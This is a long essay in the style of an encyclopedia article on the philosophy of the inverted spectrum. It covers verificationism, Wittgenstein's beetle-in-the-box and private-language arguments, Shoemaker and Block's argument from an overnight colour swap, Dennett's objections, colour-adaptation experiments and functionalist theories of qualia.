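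The positivist conclusion still has some support. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schoettle argued in 2009 that questions about what makes colour experiences the same are "cognitively meaningless".

### Does the principle pass its own test?

Critics soon asked what observation would verify the verification principle. In *Logical Positivism*, Ayer thinks the principle would be false if it were a hypothesis about how people use the word "meaning", because people commonly say that metaphysical statements have a meaning. Wittgenstein had accepted a similar criticism of his own *Tractatus*, that its statements were nonsense, and compared them to a ladder that the reader throws away after climbing it. Ayer rejects this defence because a principle that is nonsense cannot also be true.

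Ayer thought that the Vienna positivists had adopted the principle as a convention. They had noticed what scientific and everyday statements have in common, and proposed to call only such statements, along with those of logic and mathematics, meaningful. He admitted that nobody has to accept this proposal. Someone who asks whether your red is my red can therefore reject it without breaking any rule they had accepted.

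Schlick would not have been content with a convention. He denied that he was offering a theory of meaning, and challenged his opponents to say what the extra, unverifiable meaning was. They could reply that they mean by "the same" what they always mean, and that they learned this from their own experiences. Schlick would answer that this is like assuming "five o'clock on the sun" must make sense because "five o'clock here" does. Neither side can settle the matter by repeating the principle.

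The weaker versions also count too many statements as meaningful. Ayer at first required only that a statement, together with other premises, lead to a prediction that did not follow from those premises alone. Any statement S meets this test because, for any observation O, S and the premise "if S, then O" together imply O, which does not follow from the premise alone. Ayer's own example was "the Absolute is lazy", together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white". In 1946 he required that the other premises be truths of logic or open to independent test, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost any statement still qualified. Ten years later Ayer conceded that nobody had yet made the idea of support precise.

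The same difficulty affects the inverted spectrum. We can predict nothing about Invert's brain from the claim "tomatoes give Invert the quale that grass gives Nonvert" alone. If we add the bridge principle that anyone with this quale has a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex, we can predict that a tomato will produce that pattern in Invert. Whether this makes the inversion hypothesis meaningful depends on whether we can test the bridge principle or have some other reason to accept it.

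### Evidence for what nobody can see

Schlick accepted indirect evidence for things no one had directly observed. He agreed that astronomers can infer an unseen planet from irregularities in another planet's orbit, and that physicists have good evidence for atoms. But he would not allow anyone to infer the quality of another person's experience.

His electron with a hidden nucleus is a poor model for that case. The nucleus has no effects, whereas most people think that a quale does. Swapping one quale for another would leave behaviour unchanged only if the new one did the same job. Two sealed clocks, one with a spring and the other with a battery, might always show the same time. Nobody could tell them apart by their faces, but they would differ inside, and a positivist would accept that difference as real because someone could open them. An anatomist could open Invert's head too, but would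 still need a bridge principle to say which quale went with which kind of brain.

A positivist could supply this principle by definition. Schlick defined two people's experiences as similar when all their "relevant reactions" are similar, and someone might count the brain's reactions as relevant. The third step of the argument then fails for people with different brains, and the hypothesis that their experiences are inverted would be meaningful and might be true. The argument would still apply to physically identical people.

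A future theory might also provide a test that nobody can describe now. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the sun from its light. Schlick could reply that Comte had mistaken a practical obstacle for a permanent one, whereas the obstacle to comparing two people's experiences is logical. But Schlick's argument for this shows only that nobody can compare them directly, by having both. Kirchhoff could not examine the sun's material directly either. He found in the laboratory which spectral lines go with which elements, and assumed that the same laws hold in the sun.

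Researchers might look for laws of qualia in a similar way. People can report when the colours they see change, so researchers could look for the brain changes that accompany this, then use the resulting laws to compare different people. (Shoemaker and the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker later disagreed about whether comparisons within one person make comparisons between people meaningful.) Researchers would have to assume that the same laws hold in different people. A positivist will object that nobody could check this separately, as we might check what the sun contains by sampling it. But scientists often accept that nature is uniform without a separate test, because the alternative is an unexplained exception. If that is a good enough reason here too, scientists could have evidence about other people's qualia without observing those qualia.

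### The beetle in the box

Wittgenstein's most famous arguments about sensations, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), concern what words can name, although readers often group him with the positivists on whether a difference that no test could reveal is real. He did say that no one could verify the supposition that one part of mankind has one sensation of red and another part a different one.

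In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that constantly change, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein said that if these people still have a use for the word "beetle", they do not use it as the name of the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

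If the word "red" works like "beetle", Invert and Nonvert mean the same by it whatever their qualia are. This is close to what Frege said about "point". The contents of people's boxes could still differ, as Wittgenstein's own story allows. People could also still talk about those contents, since "the thing in her box" is a good description even if "beetle" is not a name for it.

Pain also differs from the beetle in that it affects what people do. People would talk just the same if their boxes were empty, but a pain makes them groan and look for an aspirin. Wittgenstein did not deny that there are pains. He wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either", and he was arguing against the idea that the word "pain" gets its meaning by labelling an inner object.

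### The diary and the private language

Wittgenstein's private-language argument concerns a language that only the speaker could understand. A secret code would not count, because someone might break it. He imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man cannot define "S" for anyone, and the sensation has no outward sign, so he fixes the meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. A week later, he has a sensation that seems the same and writes "S" again. He has only his own impression by which to judge whether he is right. Wittgenstein concluded that whatever seems right to the man will be right, so we cannot speak of being right here at all. If there is no difference between using a sign correctly and incorrectly, the sign has no meaning.

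Ayer objected in 1954 that this demands too much. Even if the man could check his memory against a public record, such as a printed timetable, he would have to recognise the figures on the page, and if that recognition also needed a check, the checking would never end. He must trust his recognition at some point, so he might as well trust it when he has the sensation. Wittgenstein's defenders reply that nobody can correct the man with the diary, as other people could if he misread a timetable.

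Whoever is right about the diary, the usual story of Invert does not need a private language. We can describe Invert's experience of tomatoes in public words, as the kind Nonvert has when looking at grass. The argument is a problem only for someone who claims to have named a quale by looking inward, without connecting the name to tomatoes, grass or anything else other people can see.

### Can a quale have a name?

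Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, develops a further argument meant to show that qualia are ineffable, in the sense that no word of a public language can name them. Suppose we introduce the word "rho" as a name for the quale that red things give us. Nobody in our community has inverted colours, and Humbert, a member with ordinary colour vision, learns the word. In another community, inversion is common, and people have introduced "rho" in the same way. Two neighbours there are Nonvert, who gets the same quale from red things as Humbert does, and Invert, who gets a different one.

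1. If "rho" names anything when Invert and Nonvert use it, it names the same quale for both, since they speak the same language.
2. When Invert uses "rho", it does not name the quale that red things give Nonvert.
3. So when Nonvert uses "rho", it does not name that quale either.
4. If "rho" names anything when Humbert and Nonvert use it, it names the same quale for both, since they use the word in the same way.
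5. So when Humbert uses "rho", it does not name the quale that red things give Humbert.

We are in the same position as Humbert, so our word does not name the quale either. Block similarly accepts that if inverted spectra are possible, public phrases such as "looking red" do not express qualia.

Critics usually reject the fourth step. When we introduced "rho", we assumed that red things give most of us the same quale. This is true in Humbert's community but false in Nonvert's, so the word may name a quale in one and fail to in the other, even though people use it in the same way. "Jade" is a similar case, because it turned out to cover two minerals that look alike. If only one had existed, jewellers could have used the word just as they did, and it would have named that mineral. The American philosopher Michael Tye instead rejects the first step, denying that neighbours who share a language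 must name the same quale.

A defender of the argument can reply that understanding "rho" requires knowing which quale it names, and that Humbert cannot know this if he cannot tell whether his neighbours have inverted colours. But this sets a high standard for understanding a word. Jewellers understood the word "jade" well enough to trade the stone long before anyone knew which mineral they had.

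Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that language cannot refer to qualia. Its conclusion contains the phrase "the quale that red things give Humbert", and is true only if that phrase picks out a quale. The argument therefore shows at most that we can describe particular qualia but cannot give them names of their own. Its second step also depends on a difference between Invert's quale and Nonvert's, so anyone who accepts the argument must reject Schlick's view that such a difference is meaningless.

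## What follows if one person's colours could swap overnight?

Schlick thought that comparing experiences made sense only within one mind. Philosophers who believe that two people could see colours differently without anyone being able to tell have therefore looked for an argument that starts with one person. They found a starting point in Wittgenstein's lecture notes of the 1930s, which describe a man who wakes up to find that red things look blue and blue things look red. The man tells everyone, and Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe him. Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, calls this apparently the first discussion of an inversion within one person. Even a positivist could accept the claim that the man's colours had swapped as meaningful, since what he says and does counts as evidence for it.

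In 1982 Sydney Shoemaker argued that anyone who accepts that one person's colours could swap overnight must also accept that two people could see colours differently all their lives without anyone being able to tell. Ned Block later defended the argument at length.

### From one morning to a lifetime

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in four steps.

1. Someone's colour qualia could swap overnight, and she would report the change.
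2. If so, she could go on to relearn her colour words until she called tomatoes "red" as readily as anyone, while still remembering that they used to look different.
3. If so, she could then forget how things used to look. She would now behave exactly as if she had lost her memory without ever having had the swap.
4. If so, someone could have swapped qualia from birth, and no test of behaviour would reveal it.

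Block describes such a case in *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007). In Stern's summary, your colours are inverted at 18, perhaps because somebody crosses the wires in your visual system. You get used to the standard colour words and come to think in them, but you remember the change clearly. Then amnesia sets in, and at 60 you remember nothing from before your fiftieth birthday. You now behave like anyone with ordinary colour vision, yet nothing that has happened since the inversion would obviously have restored your original qualia.

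Shoemaker also gave a shorter argument that two people's colour experiences could differ. Suppose red things give Fred the quale F₁ before his overnight change and a different quale, F₂, after it, while they give his neighbour Greta the quale G throughout. Since F₁ and F₂ differ, they cannot both be the same as G, so Fred's experience must differ from Greta's before the change, after it, or both. If two people's experiences can differ for a while, Shoemaker saw no reason why they could not differ all their lives.

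People who reject the conclusion have to say where the argument goes wrong. Some object that human colours are too irregularly arranged for a swap to escape every test. This objection depends on facts about human colour vision, while the others would apply even if the colours were symmetrical.

### Wittgenstein's own reservations

Wittgenstein saw that his story might lead to "a very serious situation". If someone can see green where I see red, he asked, why should this not always be so? But then the idea of seeing red "loses its use", because we could never know whether other people saw something utterly different.

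Shoemaker and Block take Wittgenstein to mean that a claim nobody can verify has no meaning. Stern thinks this is a misreading, since having a use is not the same as having a method of verification. We understand the man who wakes up and says that tomatoes look blue because he has a history of using "red" normally. If everyone's colours might always have differed, there is no such history to give anyone's complaint a meaning. Stern compares this with Descartes' doubts about the senses. We discover visual errors by looking again, so occasional errors give us no reason to think that our eyesight is always wrong.

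John Canfield objected in 2009 that Block had assumed his conclusion in the first step. Block pictures the overnight case as two people with different sensations in their heads, like thought bubbles in a cartoon, whereas Wittgenstein was describing only what we would be inclined to say about the man. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein’s Grammatical Analysis*, also accuses Block of begging the question.

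In a story Wittgenstein wrote in 1937, each person carries a board of colour samples from birth and, as a child, secretly writes each colour word beside a sample. One man always consults his board before he speaks, and he uses the words perfectly. Then we discover that he has written "red" beside the green sample. Wittgenstein denied that we had been misunderstanding the man all along, because where the man looks on his board may have nothing to do with what he means. This is persuasive about meaning, but the man's board still differs from other people's, and Block needs only a difference of that kind. Wittgenstein's followers would have to add that nothing in a person's mind corresponds to the board, which the story does not show.

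### The neurosurgical prank

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) attacks the argument's reliance on memory. He imagines an evil neurosurgeon making the overnight swap as a prank. You wake up to red grass and a yellow sky, nobody else notices anything odd, and you conclude that your qualia have been inverted.

But the surgeon could have produced this effect in two ways. One is to cross the wires early on, perhaps in the optic nerve, so that every later stage receives the opposite of its normal signal, which by hypothesis inverts your qualia. The other is to leave those pathways alone and cross the links you use to compare today's colours with remembered ones. Grass then gives you the same quale as ever, but it strikes you as the colour tomatoes used to be. You would be equally astonished and say the same things after either operation, so you could not tell by introspection which one you had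 undergone.

Dennett challenges the view that a colour swap within one person would be easier to establish than a difference between two people. That view relies on one mind having both experiences, but he replies that nobody has yesterday's experience and today's at once. Memory connects them, much as an imaginary cable might connect two people's brains, and either link might swap the colours.

### Chase and Sanborn

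Dennett's best-known example concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour of Maxwell House constant. Both thought it the best coffee in the world when they joined the company, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards have not changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds and the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

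Either man could be mistaken. The taste may have changed for Chase too gradually for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering, like an adult who returns to a childhood classroom and is surprised by how small the desks are. Or, for each man, both the taste and his standards may have changed a little.

As a crude illustration of the difficulty, suppose a man's liking for coffee is the sum of how good it tastes to him and how lenient his standards are. Both men began with 6 for taste and 4 for leniency, for a total of 10.

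| | Taste now | Leniency now | Liking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase's account of himself | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Sanborn's account of himself | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A mixture of the two | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone who knows only that the taster's liking has fallen from 10 to 4 cannot tell which row is true. According to Dennett, the taster is in the same position, because his opinion about what has changed also depends on both the taste and his way of judging it.

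Outsiders can do somewhat better. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we should not trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If physiologists find a fault in the nerves leading from Sanborn's tongue, that supports his story. Dennett accepts such evidence, and credits Shoemaker among others with the point about physiology. But he thinks it can support only the extreme accounts, in which nearly all the change is of one kind.

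Dennett then imagines that a surgeon has crossed Chase's taste nerves, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase adapts until he passes every test as he did before the operation. Suppose physiologists trace his recovery to a change in how his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes wrong to him, but his memories have changed to match. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the taste arises, so the change has restored his old taste of sugar. Dennett argues that no amount of physiological evidence could settle whether the quale arises before or after the comparison, and Chase cannot tell us either.

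This directly challenges the third step of Shoemaker's argument. Block says that at 60 your colours are still inverted and you have forgotten the change. Dennett asks why we should not say instead that your colours have returned to normal.

### How much does Dennett's objection show?

Dennett concludes that there are no qualia, by which he means private properties of experience that a person knows directly. His examples make it hard to believe that people cannot be wrong about whether their own qualia have changed, but he admits that hardly any philosopher still believed this when he was writing. He compares Chase's opinion about his sense of taste to a hunch about whether he is running a fever. But people have temperatures even though their hunches about them can be wrong, so the possibility of error about qualia does not show that qualia do not exist.

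Dennett's examples also cast doubt only on whether a person who had adapted and forgotten would still have inverted colours, while Shoemaker and Block's four-step argument requires only that she could. If Dennett's two interpretations of Chase's recovery describe different possibilities, one of them is what the third step requires. Dennett must therefore deny that they differ, and the fact that nobody could tell them apart does not show this without something like the verification principle. He does describe his examples as strengthening the "verificationist" case against qualia.

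He also argues, without relying on that principle, that anyone who says the two interpretations differ should be able to say what makes one of them true. Calling the quale the "immediate" part of the experience does not identify which stage of the process a physiologist should look at. Shoemaker gives part of an answer in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, where he holds that the character of an experience is "self-intimating". He means that part of having an experience with a certain character is that you are aware of that character, or would be if you reflected. If so, a stage of processing that could never affect what Chase is aware of would be the wrong place to look. But this concerns how sugar tastes to Chase now. It does not guarantee that he remembers correctly how it tasted before the operation, so both interpretations remain possible.

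Block thought that such criticisms "can be defeated on their own terms", but he also designed another thought experiment, Inverted Earth, partly to avoid them. It changes the colours of a person's surroundings but not the person's brain, so the person doesn't have to adapt or forget.

### Can the argument get from one person to two?

The final step goes from one person to two, and some philosophers accept every earlier step but reject this one. Shoemaker named their position the Frege-Schlick view, which holds that we can compare qualia within one person but that comparing them between people makes no sense. (Frege's remark in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* was weaker than this, but in his 1918 essay *The Thought* he called it nonsensical to ask how another person's colour sensations compare with one's own.) If the view is correct, Shoemaker's quicker argument about Fred and Greta also fails,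 because it assumes that Fred's F₁ either is or is not the same as Greta's G.

Schlick had relied on the verification principle, but Robert Stalnaker defended the view without it in 1999. Speaks (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character* that, for Stalnaker, when we describe the character of an experience, we describe how it relates to the same person's other experiences, not a feature it has on its own. Speaks mentions two analogies Stalnaker uses to show that this makes sense.

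One is the relational theory of space, on which a thing's location consists of its distances and directions from other things. If two universes had no spatial connection, nobody could sensibly ask whether a star in one was in the same place as a star in the other, although each star would have a place in its own universe.

The other analogy comes from economics, where a person's utilities are numbers that represent the strength of her preferences. Suppose Ann's utilities are 0 for water, 1 for coffee and 3 for tea. She then prefers tea to coffee twice as strongly as she prefers coffee to water. If we double each number and add 5, we get 5, 7 and 11, and the gaps are still in the ratio of two to one. On the standard theory, the new numbers describe Ann as well as the old ones. Now suppose Bob's utility for tea is 4. That is higher than Ann's on her old scale and lower than hers on the new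 one, so we cannot tell from the numbers which of them likes tea more. If qualia are like this, we can say that orange is closer to red than to green for both Ann and Bob, but not that Ann's red is the same as Bob's or different from it.

A defender of the view that comparing qualia between people makes no sense must deny that having a certain quale is the same as having something look red, because tomatoes plainly look red to most people. The view also rules out small differences between people's qualia. We could say that Smith and Jones pick different patches as pure green, but not that Smith's green is slightly bluer than Jones's.

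Stalnaker also found support in a puzzle about Shoemaker's position. According to Speaks, Shoemaker's paradox comes from assuming that brain states determine whether two people's qualia are alike, and that a person's ability to discriminate determines whether her own qualia are alike. An example shows how these assumptions can conflict. On Monday, Ann and Bea are in the same kind of brain state when they look at a tomato, so by the first assumption their qualia are the same. That night a surgeon changes the kind of brain state Ann has when she looks at a tomato, but the new kind works so similarly that she can't detect any change. By the second assumption, Ann's quale on Tuesday is the same as on Monday, and so the same as Bea's. But Ann and Bea are now in different kinds of brain state, so by the first assumption their qualia differ.

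Stalnaker would give up the comparison between Ann and Bea. We could instead accept that Ann's quale changed without her being able to notice, a kind of change Dennett says we cannot rule out. Speaks suggests a third response, that we understand well enough how an experience seems to someone at a particular time, and that another person's experience has the same character if it seems that way to them. Whether their brain states also match is then a separate question. Schlick would have objected that this takes for granted what "the same" means between people, as if we had explained what "five o'clock on the sun" means.

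Shoemaker still held that comparisons between people have definite answers, and Lycan (2007) describes Stalnaker's paper as a reply to Shoemaker's argument for this. Shoemaker's assumption about brain states can be used to defend the final step. On that assumption, tomatoes give twins with identical brains the same quale. If one twin then has Wittgenstein's overnight change, tomatoes give her a different quale from before, and so a different one from her sister's. A defender of the Frege-Schlick view can resist this only by saying that it makes no sense to call the twins' experiences alike even when their brains are identical, which is hard to accept.

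Dennett's comparison of memory to a cable raises another difficulty for the Frege-Schlick view. If two people's experiences cannot be compared because only an adjustable link connects them, the same seems to be true of one person's experiences on Monday and Tuesday. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain why memory makes comparison possible when a cable would not. If they cannot, they should either allow comparisons between people or give up comparisons within one person over time, including the overnight swap.

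### Six days with the wrong colours

Nobody has performed the surgeon's operation, but people have worn equipment that changes the colours reaching their eyes. Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, mounted a video camera on a bicycle helmet and sent its picture through a laptop to sealed goggles. The software rotated every hue by 120 degrees, so that red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. The only subjects were two of the researchers. Rick Grush wore the equipment for several hours a day for a week. Justin Knoepfler wore it for six days without a break, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark with his eyes closed.

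At first, colours were unstable. When Grush turned on his office light, which normally made no visible difference, everything changed hue, and a wooden block changed colour as he turned it in his hand. Within a few days, both men saw stable colours again. When Knoepfler took the goggles off, ordinary colours looked unstable to him for a few hours, and he flicked a light switch on and off in amazement.

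The hues did not return to normal for either man. Stop signs went on looking blue, the sky green and broccoli red. Both men soon found it easy to pick up the green block when asked, but even near the end this felt like translating. Knoepfler also took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and are usually slower if the word names a different colour. If "red" had become attached to things that were really red but looked blue, the pattern of delays should have changed. The researchers found no significant effect. The two men had therefore completed the first step of Shoemaker's argument, using goggles instead of an operation, but only part of the second.

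Their reactions adapted more than the hues they saw. Before the rotation, the men rated a set of appetising dishes about 1.1 standard deviations above average. When the hues first changed, the rating fell to about 2.1 below, and by the end it had recovered to 0.4 below. Late in the six days, Knoepfler panicked twice because everything looked normal and he thought the equipment had failed. Then he saw that his hand was purplish and realised the equipment was still working. He described the experience as losing a "this is weird" signal.

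This resembles Chase's account of himself, in which the taste stays the same but his response to it changes. But Dennett denies that we can separate an experience from everything it makes us think, feel and do. Grush and colleagues point out that on his view, Knoepfler's changing reactions were already part of a change in how things looked.

Knoepfler's memory of colours may also have changed. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually make it slightly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. Knoepfler's settings for familiar objects overshot grey by an average of 3.5% saturation before the rotation and by about 0.5% after it. The effect shrank even for things he had not seen through the goggles, such as fire engines. The researchers speculate that he was beginning to misremember what the colours were like, but his old associations may just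 have weakened.

If the men had reported after six days that stop signs looked red again, we would not know whether their experience had returned to normal or their memory had changed to match the new experience. They did not report this, so probably neither had happened, unless two changes cancelled each other out. The result is still tentative, since both subjects knew what the experiment was for and the researchers call it a pilot study. It also does not show what would happen after six years.

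### Two weeks behind tinted lenses

In another experiment, colour judgements did shift. In *Color Perception Is Mediated by a Plastic Neural Mechanism that Is Adjustable* (2002), Neitz, Carroll and colleagues had four people see the world through red or green filters for 4, 8 or 12 hours a day. Some wore tinted contact lenses or goggles, and some sat in a room with filtered lights. Most exposure periods lasted 10 days, and the longest lasted 24. Each day, before the filters went on, the participants found their unique yellow, the wavelength that looked neither reddish nor greenish to them.

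The shift in people's colour judgements grew day by day. After many days of red filters, they consistently called some lights green that they had previously called red. Ordinary after-effects of coloured light fade within minutes or hours, but people in the 4-hour condition had spent the previous 20 hours in normal light. The shift took one to two weeks to disappear after they stopped using the filters.

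The researchers explain this by a change in how the brain weighs signals from two types of cone, the long-wavelength type (L) and the medium-wavelength type (M). A light of wavelength λ looks uniquely yellow when the two signals balance:

*w* × L(λ) = M(λ)

Here L(λ) and M(λ) are the sensitivities of the cones to that light, and *w* is the weight the brain gives to the L signal. With equal weights (*w* = 1), unique yellow would be at about 545 nanometres. On average, people choose 578 nanometres, which implies a weight of about 0.64. Ten days of filters changed the weight by roughly 10%.

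Two checks suggest that the change was not in the cones. Electrical recordings from one participant's eye showed no change in the cones' relative contributions. Another participant wore a red filter over his left eye for 4 hours a day with his right eye covered, and unique yellow shifted in the covered eye too. At least part of the change must therefore have happened after the point where signals from the two eyes combine.

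The same light may have come to give people a different quale, or it may have given them the same quale while their standard for "neither reddish nor greenish" moved. Bias or carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the participants did not know which wavelength they were looking at, and the researchers calculated that even extreme changes in how people applied the standard would have effects many times too small to explain the results. But people's memory of what looks neutral could still have undergone a lasting change. Results from the covered eye cannot settle this, because both eyes would rely on the same remembered standard. A change in the weighting of cone signals is the more natural explanation, since it accounts for both the direction of the shift and its slow return. Concluding that qualia changed still requires the assumption that the quale arises after the weighting.

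The two experiments do not conflict, even though unique yellow shifted in one and red stop signs kept looking blue in the other. A red filter makes the whole scene redder on average, and the visual system can correct for that by shifting its neutral point. Rotating every hue around the colour circle leaves greys grey, so the neutral point may need little correction, and shifting it would not make the blue-looking stop signs look red again.

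## Could two people function alike and still have different experiences?

If the argument from the overnight swap works, two people could behave alike all their lives and still have different qualia when they see tomatoes. Functionalists can accept this, because people who behave alike may work differently inside. But they hold that if each inner state also has the same causes and effects in both people, their experiences must be the same. If functionalists are right, someone could find any difference between your red and mine by tracing enough of these causes and effects.

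### Defining a state by what it does

In Ned Block and Jerry Fodor's definition, which Shoemaker (1975) quotes in *Functionalism and Qualia*, functionalists classify mental states only by their relations "to inputs, outputs, and one another". A drinks machine that charges two coins is a simple example. It is either waiting for the first coin or half-paid, and we can define "half-paid" without mentioning what the machine is made of. A machine is half-paid if it has two states, *x* and *y*, such that:

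- a coin inserted in state *x* produces no drink and puts the machine in state *y*;
- a coin inserted in state *y* produces a drink and puts the machine back in state *x*;
- the machine is now in state *y*.

State *y* might be the position of a gear in one machine and an electric charge in another.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the American philosopher David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis, who wrote about inverted spectra in 1929) proposed to define mental states by their causes and effects. We would first combine common knowledge about what causes pains, beliefs and desires, and what they lead to, into one long sentence. Then we would replace each mental word with a variable and define pain as whatever state fits the variable that replaced "pain". Nobody has written this sentence out, and a realistic version would be extremely complicated.

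Functionalists disagree about which causes and effects define an experience. Block calls a theory "long-arm" if it counts things in the world, such as the tomato that causes an experience and the hand that picks up the tomato. A "short-arm" theory counts nothing beyond the skin.

On either version, if tomatoes give Invert and Nonvert different qualia, some state in Invert must have a cause or an effect that the corresponding state in Nonvert lacks. This difference need not show in behaviour. For example, another drinks machine might pass through four states instead of two and still give a drink for every second coin, so only someone who examined the mechanism could tell the two machines apart.

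### Block and Fodor's argument

*What Psychological States Are Not* (1972), by Block and Fodor, was apparently the first paper to use the inverted spectrum against functionalism.

1. If functionalism is true, functional duplicates must be in the same mental states.
2. People who have different qualia are in different mental states.
3. Two functional duplicates could have inverted qualia.
4. So functionalism is false.

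Block and Fodor gave the argument only a couple of pages and thought a functionalist might have an answer. A functionalist could say that how a pain feels is irrelevant to whether it is a pain, so pains could feel quite different to different people. Shoemaker replied that even if "pain" covers several feelings, having one particular feeling is itself a mental state, which functionalists would still have to define.

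Block and Fodor also considered the answer that the laws of nature might prevent inversion between functional duplicates. Shoemaker thought this would not help either, because if having a certain quale is the same thing as being in a certain functional state, nothing could be in that state without having the quale, even in a world with different laws.

The third premise needs the most support. Block and Fodor said that the inverted spectrum seemed coherent to them and that the verificationists had not shown otherwise. But a case can be coherent without being possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of gold. Nobody can work out by thought alone that gold has atomic number 79, so we can coherently suppose that it has another number. Yet most philosophers hold that nothing with a different atomic number could be gold. If qualia are functional states, inversion between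 functional duplicates may be impossible in the same way, however easily we seem to imagine it.

If being conceivable were enough to make something possible, the case against functionalism wouldn't need the inverted spectrum. A zombie that functions just as a person does, without having any experience, seems about as conceivable, and if zombies are possible, functionalism is false. An inverted spectrum would be better evidence than a zombie if it were biologically possible, because we know more about what can happen to eyes and brains than about imaginary creatures. But biology offers clear support only for inversion between people who behave alike. Shoemaker later wrote that it "seems a short step" from there to inversion between functional duplicates, but functionalists reject that step.

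### Is there anything left over to differ?

Some functionalists, including Gilbert Harman and Daniel Dennett, deny that such a case is possible. *Intentionality and Qualia* lists both among those who reject qualia in the sense of features of experience that we can find by introspection and that can vary while what the experience represents stays the same. Harman argued in 1990 that when a woman looks at a tree, all the colours she is aware of belong to the tree and its surroundings, and that if she tries to attend to her experience instead, she finds only more features of the tree. Invert and Nonvert both see a tomato as red, and Harman thought neither would find by introspection any further quality that could make their experiences differ.

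Dennett does not separate an experience from what it makes people think, feel and do, so in his view, if two people respond to tomatoes in all the same ways, there is nothing left that could be inverted. He calls the inverted spectrum "one of philosophy's most virulent memes". Many functionalists add that the colours humans see are too irregularly arranged for a swap to go unnoticed, but Harman's and Dennett's arguments do not depend on this.

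These arguments persuade people who already doubt that a colour experience has a character of its own. People who find it obvious that seeing red differs from seeing green in more than its effects will say that Harman and Dennett have described everything about the experience except its quale.

### Shoemaker's compromise

Sydney Shoemaker was attracted to functionalism but thought that functional duplicates could have inverted spectra. To reconcile these views, he defined some facts about qualia functionally but not others. In *Functionalism and Qualia*, he proposed that two of a person's experiences are similar if they tend to make that person believe that the things perceived are similar. For instance, oranges and lemons give me similar qualia if my experiences of them tend to make me believe that their colours are alike. Because this defines similarity by its effects on belief, the similarities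 among one person's experiences must match those among a functional duplicate's.

Shoemaker could then say what it is to see something as blue without mentioning any particular quale. A person sees something as blue, roughly, if:

- things of each colour normally give that person a quale of their own, and the similarities between these qualia match the similarities between the colours;
- the person now has the quale that goes with blue, because of something blue in view;
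- the person therefore believes that something blue is there.

Invert and Nonvert both satisfy this definition when they look at the sky, because it requires only that each of them have some quale for blue things, not a particular one. According to Ross, Shoemaker later identified each quale with a neurophysiological property, so a person's quale depends on which kind of brain state plays the role. Austen Clark, by contrast, thought that a scientific account of the similarities would be enough to explain the qualia as well. His critics object that two people could have the same whole pattern of similarities even if their individual qualia were exchanged.

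Shoemaker also gave an argument against zombies that leaves inversion possible. Pain makes people believe that they feel a certain way, and the same state in a functional duplicate must produce the same kind of belief. If a duplicate could have that belief and feel nothing, then my own belief that I am in pain would not show that I feel anything either. Shoemaker thought it absurd that ordinary talk about feelings could be about something nobody can know, even in their own case. The argument gives no reason to think that the duplicate's pain feels the same as mine, because a different feeling could produce the same kind of belief.

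He also described how people could find out that one man's spectrum had been inverted. Divide the spectrum into six bands, A to F. One day George reports that the two end bands, A and F, have swapped places and that the order of shades within each is reversed. He now easily distinguishes shades on either side of the A–B boundary that he used to confuse, and he confuses some shades of A and E that he used to distinguish. Later B and E swap in the same way, and finally C and D, and each swap changes which shades he can tell apart. After the last one, his judgements of similarity are the same as at the start, but he says that every colour looks the way its opposite used to. The evidence for each of the three swaps supports his claim that the whole spectrum has been inverted.

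Shoemaker suggested that two people might fuse into one person who remembered both sets of experiences and could compare them. Without such a fusion, his view implies that we should look for differences between their brains, but it does not specify which differences matter. Any two brains differ in countless details, and Shoemaker's critics doubt that describing any of them would explain why a person has one quale rather than another. Even so, Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) reports that some functionalists had returned to physical accounts of qualia because of examples like inversion.

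### Mad pain and Martian pain

David Lewis also thought that what a state is made of can matter, but in a different way. He imagined a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it turns his mind to mathematics instead of making him groan. He also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury much as we do, but whose pain consists of fluid filling small cavities in his feet. Lewis thought both could be in pain. The madman would have no pain if pain were simply whatever plays the usual role in the individual, and the Martian would have none if pain were a particular state of human nerves.

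Lewis held that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) lists Lewis's four considerations for choosing this population.

| Consideration | Madman, judged as a human | Martian, judged as a Martian |
|---|---|---|
| The population is us, since "pain" is our word | yes | no |
| The creature belongs to the population | yes | yes |
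| The creature is not exceptional in the population | no | yes |
| The population is a natural kind, such as a species | yes | yes |

Meeting three of the four criteria is enough in both cases. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most human beings.

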